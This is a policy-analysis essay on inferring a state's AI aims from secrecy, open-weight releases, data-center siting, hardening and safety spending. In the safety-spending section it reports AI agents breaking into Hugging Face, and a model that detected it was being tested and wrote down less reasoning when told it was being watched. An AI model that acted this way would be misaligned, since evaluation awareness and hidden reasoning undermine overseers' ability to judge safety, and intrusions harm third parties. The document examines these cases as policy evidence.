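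American labs became more secretive well before the US government asked them to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, hardware and training data, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its commercial position. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred a secret bomb project from the absence of fission papers in journals. Someone who reasoned the same way about the AI labs might have inferred a secret state project, but the simpler explanation was that the labs had become businesses and were protecting their products.

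Secrecy is now common among American labs, so a small increase in it is weak evidence of the state's aims. Several Chinese labs have become more open and published detailed accounts of how they train their models. If they suddenly stopped publishing, that would be more informative than if an American lab did, especially if several companies stopped at once.

Classified contracts are harder to interpret, since outsiders may learn that one exists but not what it covers. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex, and in June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for agencies that handle classified information. Such work shows that a government uses the models for matters it wants to hide, but this is weak evidence of its aims, because every army hides its targets and intelligence sources. There may also be more classified work than the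 public record shows, because a government can put work into special access programs and may conceal that those programs exist.

Of China's secrecy measures in AI, limits on travel have attracted the most attention. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might have them detained as a bargaining chip. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at America's request. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that the lab's parent company was holding their passports.

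Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't easily tell how many people the limits affect. China has long controlled the travel of officials and employees of state bodies, and its state secrets law requires people with access to secrets to get approval before they go abroad. Applying similar treatment to a private lab seems new. In the United States, people with security clearances, including lab employees, must report foreign trips. If Washington extended that duty to researchers without clearances, a Chinese analyst would have a comparable change to explain.

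Travel limits suggest that officials value what researchers know, but they reveal much less about what the state wants to do with that knowledge. Both of the reported Chinese fears are defensive, and a company could hold its best engineers' passports solely because it worried that an American competitor might hire them.

People can also vanish from public work. Flerov himself left the war effort for the secret Soviet bomb project in 1943, and an American who had tracked his publications might have wondered where he was. But an AI researcher who stops publishing has usually joined a company or started one. Better evidence would be a group of specialists from different employers who stopped publishing in the same months and did not reappear in new jobs. To notice this, an analyst would need a list of names compiled before they stopped.

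### Innocent reasons for secrecy

A state that only wanted to prevent the theft of its models would have to do many things that look like preparation for war. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five security levels that RAND researchers drew up for protecting model weights. The lowest stops amateur hackers, while the highest, SL5, should withstand a foreign intelligence operation with 1,000 or more people, who might recruit employees, tamper with chips before delivery, and study a building's power use for clues about the models inside.

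Protection on that scale would mean thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no connection to outside networks, and rooms where phones are banned. Investigators would look into employees' finances and question their friends. The lab would monitor its own staff, and two people would have to approve each sensitive step. From outside, the lab would resemble Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bomb.

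The scope of the secrecy gives some evidence of its purpose. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, points out that most lab work does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest isolation would apply only to small groups. If a state isolates those groups and lets everyone else publish and travel, its conduct fits a fear of theft. Protecting the weights would not explain also hiding which subjects its labs study, although protecting trade secrets might.

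Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned of losing foreign-born researchers, and the loss could be large, since by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China. Turning most of them away would show how much Washington feared spies, but a government seeking dominance would fear spies at least as much as one with other aims.

Even a state with nothing to hide about its aims may have good reason to refuse inspection, as Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To show that it is keeping an arms agreement, a state has to let its rival see what it is doing, but the same access may show the rival where to strike or reveal a weakness that makes an attack look worthwhile. An agreement can work only if some level of access proves compliance without exposing the state to that danger. Often no such level exists, and the two sides keep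 arming although both would prefer to save the money.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. International inspectors needed wide access to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. But some of the sites they wanted to see were used by the forces that protected him, and he had reason to think the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and many governments took this as proof that it still had weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its stocks in 1991.

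Flerov and the governments that misjudged Iraq both inferred a hidden weapons program from concealment. But American physicists had few ordinary reasons to stop publishing on fission, whereas a dictator with enemies at home and abroad had many reasons to keep foreigners out of his security compounds. A state asked to reveal its largest computing clusters and how well it protects them would be closer to Iraq's position, because the answers would help a saboteur.

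### Secrecy and risk in a technology race

Openness might at least seem the more responsible choice, and so a hint of good intentions. A formal model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gives reasons to doubt this. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, and an accident would harm both. Each starts with a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The probability that state 1 wins is

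1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how far a small lead settles it. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η stands for enmity.

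Emery-Xu and his colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, because doing so would not change the result, while states that discover they are nearly level sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of a safe outcome if the leader wins, while a lead of 0.09 gives only 10%.

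When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which suspect they are behind and gamble. In the paper's simulation with strong enmity, secrecy is riskier than public knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and public knowledge is riskier above that. The paper illustrates the pattern with four historical cases.

| What the states know | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own capability | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: low risk | The US-Soviet missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
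| Capabilities are public | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

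These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. South Africa's secrecy may have prevented a race, for instance, but no neighbor was close to a bomb. The model also concerns uncertainty about capabilities and assigns secrecy to states instead of letting them choose it, so it can't show which kind of state would prefer secrecy. But it implies that a state that cared only about avoiding an accident might sometimes want to conceal how close a race had become, so an analyst should not automatically give a government credit for revealing its progress.

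Emery-Xu and his colleagues also suggest that secrecy tends to grow as success looks more certain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. If they are right, a sudden silence about AI could mean that leaders believe they are near a breakthrough. But the American censorship was in place by the summer of 1940, when the bomb was still very uncertain, which fits the theory poorly. Weart's evidence suggests that the war led to the censorship. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis".

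### Open-weight models

China's leading private labs have made more of their work public than most of their American competitors have. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it trained the model. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have also released the weights of strong models. If secrecy is a reason for suspicion, this openness should be reassuring.

An open release, like a project that gives its partners their own copies of the weights, is hard to fake in one respect, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But this applies only to a model that rivals want and do not already have. When a lab is behind, releasing its model gives the leader almost nothing, and the state can still withhold a better model or a version adapted for its army.

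Followers also have commercial reasons to be open. A free model attracts users who would not pay for the second-best product, and foreign companies can run it on their own computers without sending data to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that closed models give only temporary protection from competitors and that openness helps attract talent. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of an OpenAI model. If so, the model DeepSeek gave away had cost it less to make.

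American companies have behaved similarly. Meta released the weights of its Llama models while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released in future. The same month, the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open models because they could become global standards, and said they had "geostrategic value". A government can therefore support openness in order to beat its rivals.

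Scientists had mixed motives for openness long before advanced AI. In 1939 Szilard tried to organize a ban on publishing fission results, and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join. As Weart explains, Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but he also doubted that others would keep to the pact, and his team might have lost funding for nuclear power if someone else had published first. His next paper prompted German scientists to alert their government to the possibilities of uranium. Joliot did not want to help Hitler, so the consequences of his openness were a poor guide to his aims.

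Suppose that 70% of security-seeking states and 60% of dominance-seeking states would let their labs release their best models when those labs are behind. An analyst who is 50% confident that a state seeks security should then become only 54% confident after seeing a release. If the figures for states whose labs are ahead were 20% and 5%, a release should raise the analyst's confidence from 50% to 80%. Chinese releases will be much better evidence that China seeks security if they continue after a Chinese lab has taken a clear lead.

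If a Chinese lab took the lead and then closed its models, the decision might be the lab's own, most likely made for profit. An order from Beijing to close them would be better evidence that the state wanted the capability for itself, although a government that feared theft might give the same order. Beijing has the power to intervene, and in 2020 it extended its export controls to the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. It has not stopped the release of AI models, which suggests that it sees some benefit in releasing them, or at least no great danger.

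## Where data centers are built and how they are protected

Outsiders can find and measure large data centers more easily than almost any other part of a national AI program. A government can stop its scientists from publishing, but it would struggle to hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Outsiders have much more trouble working out what the data centers are for.

### What outsiders can see

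Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organization measures these sites without secret intelligence, using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse but frequent, so they show roughly when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, show individual fans on the cooling units.

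Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The chips produce so much heat that rows of fan-topped cooling units usually cover the roof or surround the walls. Backup diesel generators stand in a line beside the building. A substation connects the site to the power grid. Chinese substations are often indoors, but the cables coming out of them are visible.

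Satellite images also show fences, gatehouses and air-defense launchers. These are harder to interpret, since a launcher near a data center may be there to protect a nearby refinery.

Small sites are much easier to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A smaller data center looks like an ordinary building, and there are far more of those to check. They note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, some belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

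In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, but thought the true figure could be between 30% and 78%. Most of the sites in the database are American. An analyst who treated it as complete would overestimate how much of the world's AI computing is in the United States.

A state might also try to hide chips in unusual places, such as on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated how easily outsiders could detect a data center there, or established whether one could be large enough to train a frontier model.

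### Estimating a site's size

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), shows how the estimates work. According to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, a company filing described an expansion of at least 220,000 processors and more than 400 MW. Including that expansion, Epoch AI put the power of the site's AI servers at about 830 MW in June 2026. It multiplies this by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment, which gives 946 MW.

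Cooling units and gas turbines are visible from above, so both can be used to check the estimate based on the filing. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and type of cooling units limit how many chips a site can run. The cooling at Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of computing equipment, and its gas turbines could power about 900 MW. Both figures are within about 10% of the estimate.

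Satellite images can also reveal exaggerated claims about a data center's capacity. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt (1,000 MW), an image published by Epoch AI researchers showed cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

The method sometimes goes wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

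Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW, or 18% of the power of Colossus 2. Its Huawei chips do less work per watt, so it has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI often has to infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

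### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect estimate of a site's size would not reveal its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from one that does other kinds of computing. Infrared images may show that a site is in use, because chips running around the clock keep it at a steady temperature. But they would not show what the chips are used for, since the heat would be the same whether the chips were used to plan an invasion or write advertisements.

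Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of the Memphis site. SpaceXAI is one of the labs with a Pentagon contract, while the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products. If the site's owner moved a block of chips between these two labs, the change would not be visible from above. Epoch AI could name this site's users, but the contracts that identify a data center's users are often secret.

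Measuring a site's electricity use hour by hour could help a rival tell whether the site trains models or runs them for users. A long training run draws power day and night, while demand from users rises and falls with the working day. But armies and companies both train and use models, so this may not show whether a site is military or commercial.

### Fordow and its civilian benchmark

Governments have sometimes inferred a building's purpose from its design. In the best-known case, President Obama revealed on September 25, 2009, that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. He said its size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program".

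An enrichment plant uses centrifuges to increase the share of uranium that splits easily. Power reactors usually need a share of 3% to 5%, and bombs about 90%. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, each able to do roughly one unit of enrichment work a year. A year's fuel for a large power reactor takes more than 100,000 units, so Fordow would have needed over 30 years to produce it. But American officials estimated that the same machines could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year.

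The Americans could draw this conclusion because physics determines how much fuel a reactor needs, and engineers can look up the amount. Iran also had a larger plant at Natanz, planned for about 50,000 centrifuges, so its civilian program had no obvious use for a small one. Fordow's secrecy and its location on a Revolutionary Guards base added to the suspicion. Satellite images showed construction and tunnels, but the United States needed other intelligence to learn what Iran meant to put inside.

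Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it wanted a protected backup because others had threatened to bomb Natanz. After the first inspection, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, described Fordow as "a hole in a mountain" and nothing to worry about. Iran's fear was reasonable, since American bombers attacked both sites in June 2025, but it explains why Iran built Fordow inside a mountain better than it explains why Iran kept the site secret. Analysts who studied Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 concluded that Iran had originally designed Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium, which supported the American reading.

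Even so, the size of the plant was evidence that Iran wanted the ability to build a bomb. It could not show whether Iran wanted the bomb to deter an attack or to coerce its neighbors.

AI has no close equivalent to a reactor's fuel needs, so nobody can say how many chips are too few or too many for peaceful use. An analyst might instead look for a very large site with no visible customers. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and a commercial owner spending that much would normally have lenders, tenants and revenue. If no company's accounts could explain a site of that size, a secret state program would be more likely.

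But a data center without customers may just be a bad investment. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) mentions reports that many of China's AI data centers are unused. A state laboratory doing climate research might have no paying customers either.

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant with its declared design, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar checks for rooms where a data center could hide undeclared chips. Such a check could show that the building matched its plans, but inspectors would still have no standard for deciding whether a peaceful country needed the building.

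### The attacks in the Gulf

A state might harden a data center, or protect it against attack, by thickening its walls, burying it or surrounding it with air defenses. Hardening a commercial site would have looked strange before Iran struck Amazon's data centers in March 2026. Amazon said that drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

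Iranian media reportedly justified the attack in Bahrain by saying that such centers support enemy military and intelligence work. If that was the real reason, Iran faced the problem described above. It could not see whose work was being done in a commercial building, and it attacked anyway. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, treat the strikes as an example of how one state could hold back another's AI. They compare data centers with airfields and aircraft carriers, which also keep a valuable capability where an enemy can hit it.

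The attacks make hardening weaker evidence of a state's aims. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a state seeks dominance, and that in peacetime 60% of dominance-seeking states and 30% of security-seeking states would harden their sites. Seeing a hardened site would then raise the analyst's estimate to 33%. If attacks elsewhere raise the security-seeking share to 50%, dominance-seeking states are only 1.2 times as likely to harden as security-seeking ones, instead of twice as likely, and the same observation would raise the estimate only to 23%.

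An unprotected site also becomes less reassuring after the attacks. With the peacetime figures, finding one would lower the probability that the state seeks dominance from 20% to 12.5%. After the attacks, it would lower that probability only to 17%, because only half of the security-seeking states still have unprotected sites.

A state can harden a site against very different attackers, and these figures don't distinguish between them. A one-way attack drone typically carries a few tens of kilograms of explosive, so a concrete roof and some short-range air defenses would help a good deal. Fordow's centrifuges are under an estimated 80 meters of rock. A state needs that depth only if it expects an attacker with very heavy bombs, such as the 13,600-kilogram ones that American aircraft dropped there.

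An analyst can get a rough baseline by comparing a data center's protection with its likely attackers. An Emirati data center with anti-drone guns needs no special explanation after March 2026. One deep inside a mountain would be more surprising, unless its owners had quarreled with the United States. Chinese planners have to worry about American bombers, so a deep site in China would be easier to explain as ordinary caution.

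Analysts can also check whether the state has protected everything the chips need to run. Clancy and Naugle include electricity and water among the things an adversary could target. If a data center is underground but its cooling units and substation are in the open, an attacker can shut it down without reaching the chips. Burying the power supply and cooling as well would cost much more. It would show that the owner expected a determined attack, but not whether the owner had done anything to provoke one.

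### Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on satellite images of a construction site about 30 kilometers southwest of central Beijing. US officials believed that China was building a wartime command center there, with bunkers for its leaders. The site, which some people call Beijing Military City, covers about 1,500 acres. According to Taiwan News, Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that studies such images, saw signs of several possible underground facilities and connecting passageways but wanted more information. Observers had seen no military presence there.

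Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* quotes Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, as saying that the bunker, "if confirmed", signaled an intent to build "an advanced nuclear warfighting capability". But the United States has had command bunkers inside mountains since the Cold War, and any nuclear power has reason to want its leaders to survive a first strike, whether or not it plans to start a war.

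Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suspects that the site may have another purpose. He mentions briefly in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics* that China might be considering it for a huge data center campus for artificial general intelligence, and he makes the full argument in a newsletter post, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He argues there that a command center would justify heavy security and give officials a plausible explanation for the digging. The site is large, has room to grow and is near Qinglong Lake, which could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He also argues that training works best when all the chips are on one campus, because sending data between distant sites causes delays.

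Webster calls this only a possibility. He says he looked briefly, without specialist training, for the outward signs of a data center and found no public evidence of large computing facilities there. He adds that a government committed to a covert program would try to hide the evidence.

The physical arguments are weaker than they look. Webster compares the site's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for a Meta campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is roughly the floor area Meta announced for its buildings, and the land there covers more than 2,000 acres. Beijing Military City is closer in size to the land set aside at Fort Bliss, so a large data center would fit, but one would also fit on many other construction sites.

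The lake would not hide much either. One gigawatt of waste heat would warm a million cubic meters of water by one degree Celsius in about 70 minutes. A lake ten times as large would warm by about two degrees a day until it lost heat to the air as fast as it gained it. In a Beijing winter, infrared satellites could detect the warm lake, and ordinary photographs might show open water while neighboring lakes were frozen. Companies have also started to spread training across distant sites, which makes a single campus less necessary.

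The better China could hide such a project, the less the lack of evidence should reassure an analyst. If an analyst starts with a 5% chance that the site contains a large AI campus, and such a campus would show recognizable signs 60% of the time, seeing none should lower the estimate to about 2%. If signs would appear only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 4.5%. Heat and electricity use on the scale Webster has in mind are hard to conceal, which favors the 2% estimate, at least once the chips are running. A small cluster for the command center's own use would be far easier to hide, but it would be unremarkable.

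His earlier article gives another reason for doubt. He saw little public evidence then that the Chinese state considered an AGI breakthrough a serious medium-term threat requiring extreme measures. A secret campus beneath a wartime headquarters would be such a measure. Finding one would be good evidence that China's leaders had changed their minds about AGI, though they might still want it mainly because they feared an American lead.

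### Far from cities, or underground

Some strategists want states to leave their data centers exposed to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects, through cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, physical strikes. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). To keep it stable, they propose that states build AI data centers far from population centers, let rivals observe them, and tell each other in advance how a confrontation would escalate.

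Remote sites serve this plan because an attack on a data center in a desert would kill fewer people than an attack on one in a suburb, so the attacked state would be under less pressure to retaliate against cities. This also makes the threat of attack more credible, which gives a state planning a bid for dominance more to fear.

A state could therefore choose a remote site to reassure its rivals, but most owners choose remote sites for their cheap land and power. China has been moving computing to its poorer western provinces under its "Eastern data, Western computing" plan, first proposed in 2020. Asia Financial describes eight planned computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers, which would use the rural west's resources to serve the crowded east. Large American sites have gone up on the plains of Texas for similar reasons. A remote location should barely change an analyst's view of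 a state's aims, unless the state gave up a better site to build there.

If fear of sabotage keeps a state from attempting a takeover, burying its data centers could remove that restraint, and a rival may assume that the state buried them for this reason. The state could sincerely reply that it only wanted to stop terrorists or drones, and the same protection could serve either purpose.

Burying a data center can also give a rival a reason to attack before the work is finished. In 2011 and 2012 the Israeli defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", once it had enough centrifuges underground at Fordow to be safe from an Israeli attack. He meant that Israel might have to act before then. A rival that saw a state digging a hall for AI chips could reason the same way and strike before the hall was covered, even if it had no proof of hostile aims. A state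 that wants to harden its sites for innocent reasons would do well to explain those reasons before it starts digging.

Protecting the chips in a data center would reassure their owner without giving a rival the same comfort. Hardened silos made nuclear missiles more likely to survive a surprise attack, so their owners had less reason to fire early in a crisis. But a surviving missile deters by threatening retaliation, and its owner need never fire it, while a surviving data center keeps improving its owner's AI, which is what the rival wanted to stop.

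Companies sometimes put data centers underground for security and, in places, cheap cooling. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has one in hillside tunnels in Guizhou province, and a Norwegian firm runs one in a former mine. These examples make an underground site less suspicious, although a state that moved its largest training clusters below ground would be doing something no company has found worthwhile. It would also have trouble keeping the work secret, because intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to look for underground construction and the heat from the chips has to be released outside the site.

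### Military bases and foreign soil

A data center on military land is usually less suspicious than it looks. In 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers and new power plants, including Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and Savannah River, which made plutonium for the American arsenal. A Chinese analyst could easily see those choices as evidence of military aims. But old weapons sites also have empty land, strong grid connections and a federal owner, all of which help developers build quickly.

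Outsiders can learn more about a state's aims from the terms on which customers can use a data center than from its location. The planned data center at Fort Bliss may sell spare computing to anyone, which suggests that the Army wants a share of a commercial business. If the Army later took all the capacity or moved the commercial tenants out, it would be putting its own needs first. Outsiders might notice such a change from canceled contracts or new fences inside the existing ones. They would then know who was using the chips but not necessarily why, because an army preparing to defend an ally might also want all of them.

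Computing abroad gives other governments some power over the state that relies on it. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing. The host of such a site could cut off its electricity, and a site in the Gulf might be within range of drones that could not reach Texas. A state planning a war would hesitate to leave essential computing in such a place. The idea of chip escrow, in which a state would keep chips in another country as a guarantee of good behavior, relies on the same vulnerability.

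States have other reasons to build abroad. Webster suggests that encouraging construction overseas would let the United States share the financial risk with its allies if it committed to an all-out race for AGI, though it might also give Chinese companies access to advanced chips. An overseas data center can also increase a state's influence. If a Gulf country's banks and ministries come to rely on models that American companies run, Washington could threaten to have the models switched off, and the data center would then give each government leverage over the other.

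An analyst should therefore ask what would happen if a state lost its foreign sites tomorrow. A state with 5% of its frontier computing abroad could lose it and still carry out almost any plan, but one with half abroad would have to think hard before attacking anyone its hosts wanted to protect. Since the strikes of March 2026, even a peaceful government has had a good reason to bring its most important chips home, so moving them out of the Gulf would be weak evidence of hostile aims.

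## The share of effort given to safety

Safety work takes chips, staff and time that a program could otherwise put into a stronger model. A state that accepts this loss might care more about avoiding an accident than about winning. But analysts can't tell from satellite images what share of a data center's chips does safety work, and programs don't all count safety work in the same way. Some safety work would also be useful to a state bent on conquest.

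### Two percent or twenty

The share of effort given to safety is a fraction, and a lab has a lot of freedom in choosing both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year, including the following sums.

| Work | Yearly spending | Running total as a share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Research on keeping future models under human control | $200 million | 2% |
| Testing models before release | $300 million | 5% |
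| Monitoring models in use | $500 million | 10% |
| Blocking requests for help with crimes or weapons | $400 million | 14% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | $600 million | 20% |

A critic who counted only the first row would report 2%, while the lab's press office could truthfully report 20%. Changing the denominator has the same effect. If only $1 billion of the total goes to research, the $200 million in the first row is 20% of the research budget.

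This confusion arose over a real figure in August 2026, when OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its models. Constantin (2026) reported the system's overhead in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* misstated this as 20% of AI companies' resources. The article's text correctly says that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, and that the amount varies with the workload. Monitoring would take about 2% of the company's new total if those models used a tenth of its computing, and about 9% if they used half.

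Other measures have their own problems. Counting staff misses engineers who work on safety for part of the week. Counting papers favors labs that publish and misses unpublished work. Computing power is a poor measure of research that depends more on thinking than on computation. Time lost to delays is attractive because it measures what a lab gave up, but to calculate it an outsider has to know when the lab would otherwise have finished.

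Some claims are too vague to check. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. An analyst could not tell from this whether he meant 5% or 50%, or how he measured effort.

### Safety for whom

Even an exact percentage of effort given to safety would include work that should not reassure a rival. Much safety research aims to make a model do what its operator intends. A government planning to coerce its neighbors needs this as much as any other, because a disobedient model could ruin an operation or attack the wrong target. No general would want a cyberweapon to behave as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A state seeking dominance would also pay to protect its model weights from theft and to prevent accidents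 on its own soil.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Brundage avoids the word "safety" because people often use it to mean avoiding accidents, which leaves out deliberate harm. He wants outsiders to be confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal the means to cause one. Outsiders should also be able to trust what the developer says about risks and about how it uses its technology. The developer should have no current plan to harm others, and outsiders should be able to see a change of plan early enough to respond. Most safety spending serves only the aim of preventing accidental catastrophe.

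Limits on harmful use come closer to the last one if they bind the state as well as the public. A filter that stops customers from designing a virus doesn't restrict a government that can switch it off for its own scientists. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a state can strongly object to limits on its own use.

The value of outside testing depends on who the testers are and what they may reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same kind of access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the labs have not fully kept this promise because they also want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a determined company could probably game any rules for risk reports.

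Even with good access, testers may be unable to reach a conclusion. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that researchers were testing it. When the researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

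Even a state that seeks dominance might share safety findings to help a rival avoid accidents, if an accident abroad could affect its own territory. But methods that make models more reliable also make them more useful to an army, so a state that hoped to keep a military lead would be reluctant to publish its best methods.

Suppose that 80% of security-seeking states and 70% of dominance-seeking states spend heavily on making models obey. An analyst who starts at 50% confidence that a state seeks security should move only to 53% after seeing such spending. Now suppose that 30% of security-seeking states and 5% of dominance-seeking states let foreign experts test their best models and publish the results. An analyst who sees a state do this should move from 50% to 86%, and one who finds that it doesn't should drop only to 42%.

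Low spending on safety does not prove ambition either. In the race model of Emery-Xu and his colleagues, a state that suspects it is behind cuts safety to catch up, regardless of what it would do if it won.

### What self-interest would pay for

Patell and Guest consider a government that puts researchers and money into making models follow a model specification, a document that describes how the developer wants its model to behave. This spending might work as a costly signal, but its value may depend on how much developers and governments would have invested anyway, since both want models that follow instructions. Patell and Guest think the spending may be of limited value as a signal without a public statement of intended restraint.

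The same reasoning plausibly applies to most safety work. If a program spends $1.2 billion on safety and self-interest would have led it to spend $1 billion, only the other $200 million could be evidence of anything more than self-interest. A smaller program that spent $300 million on safety, when self-interest would have justified $50 million, would be sacrificing more ($250 million), even though its safety budget was a quarter of the size.

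Nobody can observe what a program would have spent by default, and that amount changes with events. A lab whose agents have just broken into another company faces lawsuits, angry customers and possible regulation, so it will spend more on monitoring even if its leaders care only about profit. If safety budgets rise across the industry after such an incident, an analyst should attribute much of the rise to fear of another incident.

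### Delays and transfers in 2026

OpenAI slowed down just after such an incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on August 18, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Rodriguez puts the pause in the largest run at a few weeks. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

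These pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, so they were real sacrifices. But a company in its position had strong commercial reasons to pause.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On November 30 the company announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, a closer match between the model's behavior and what people intend.

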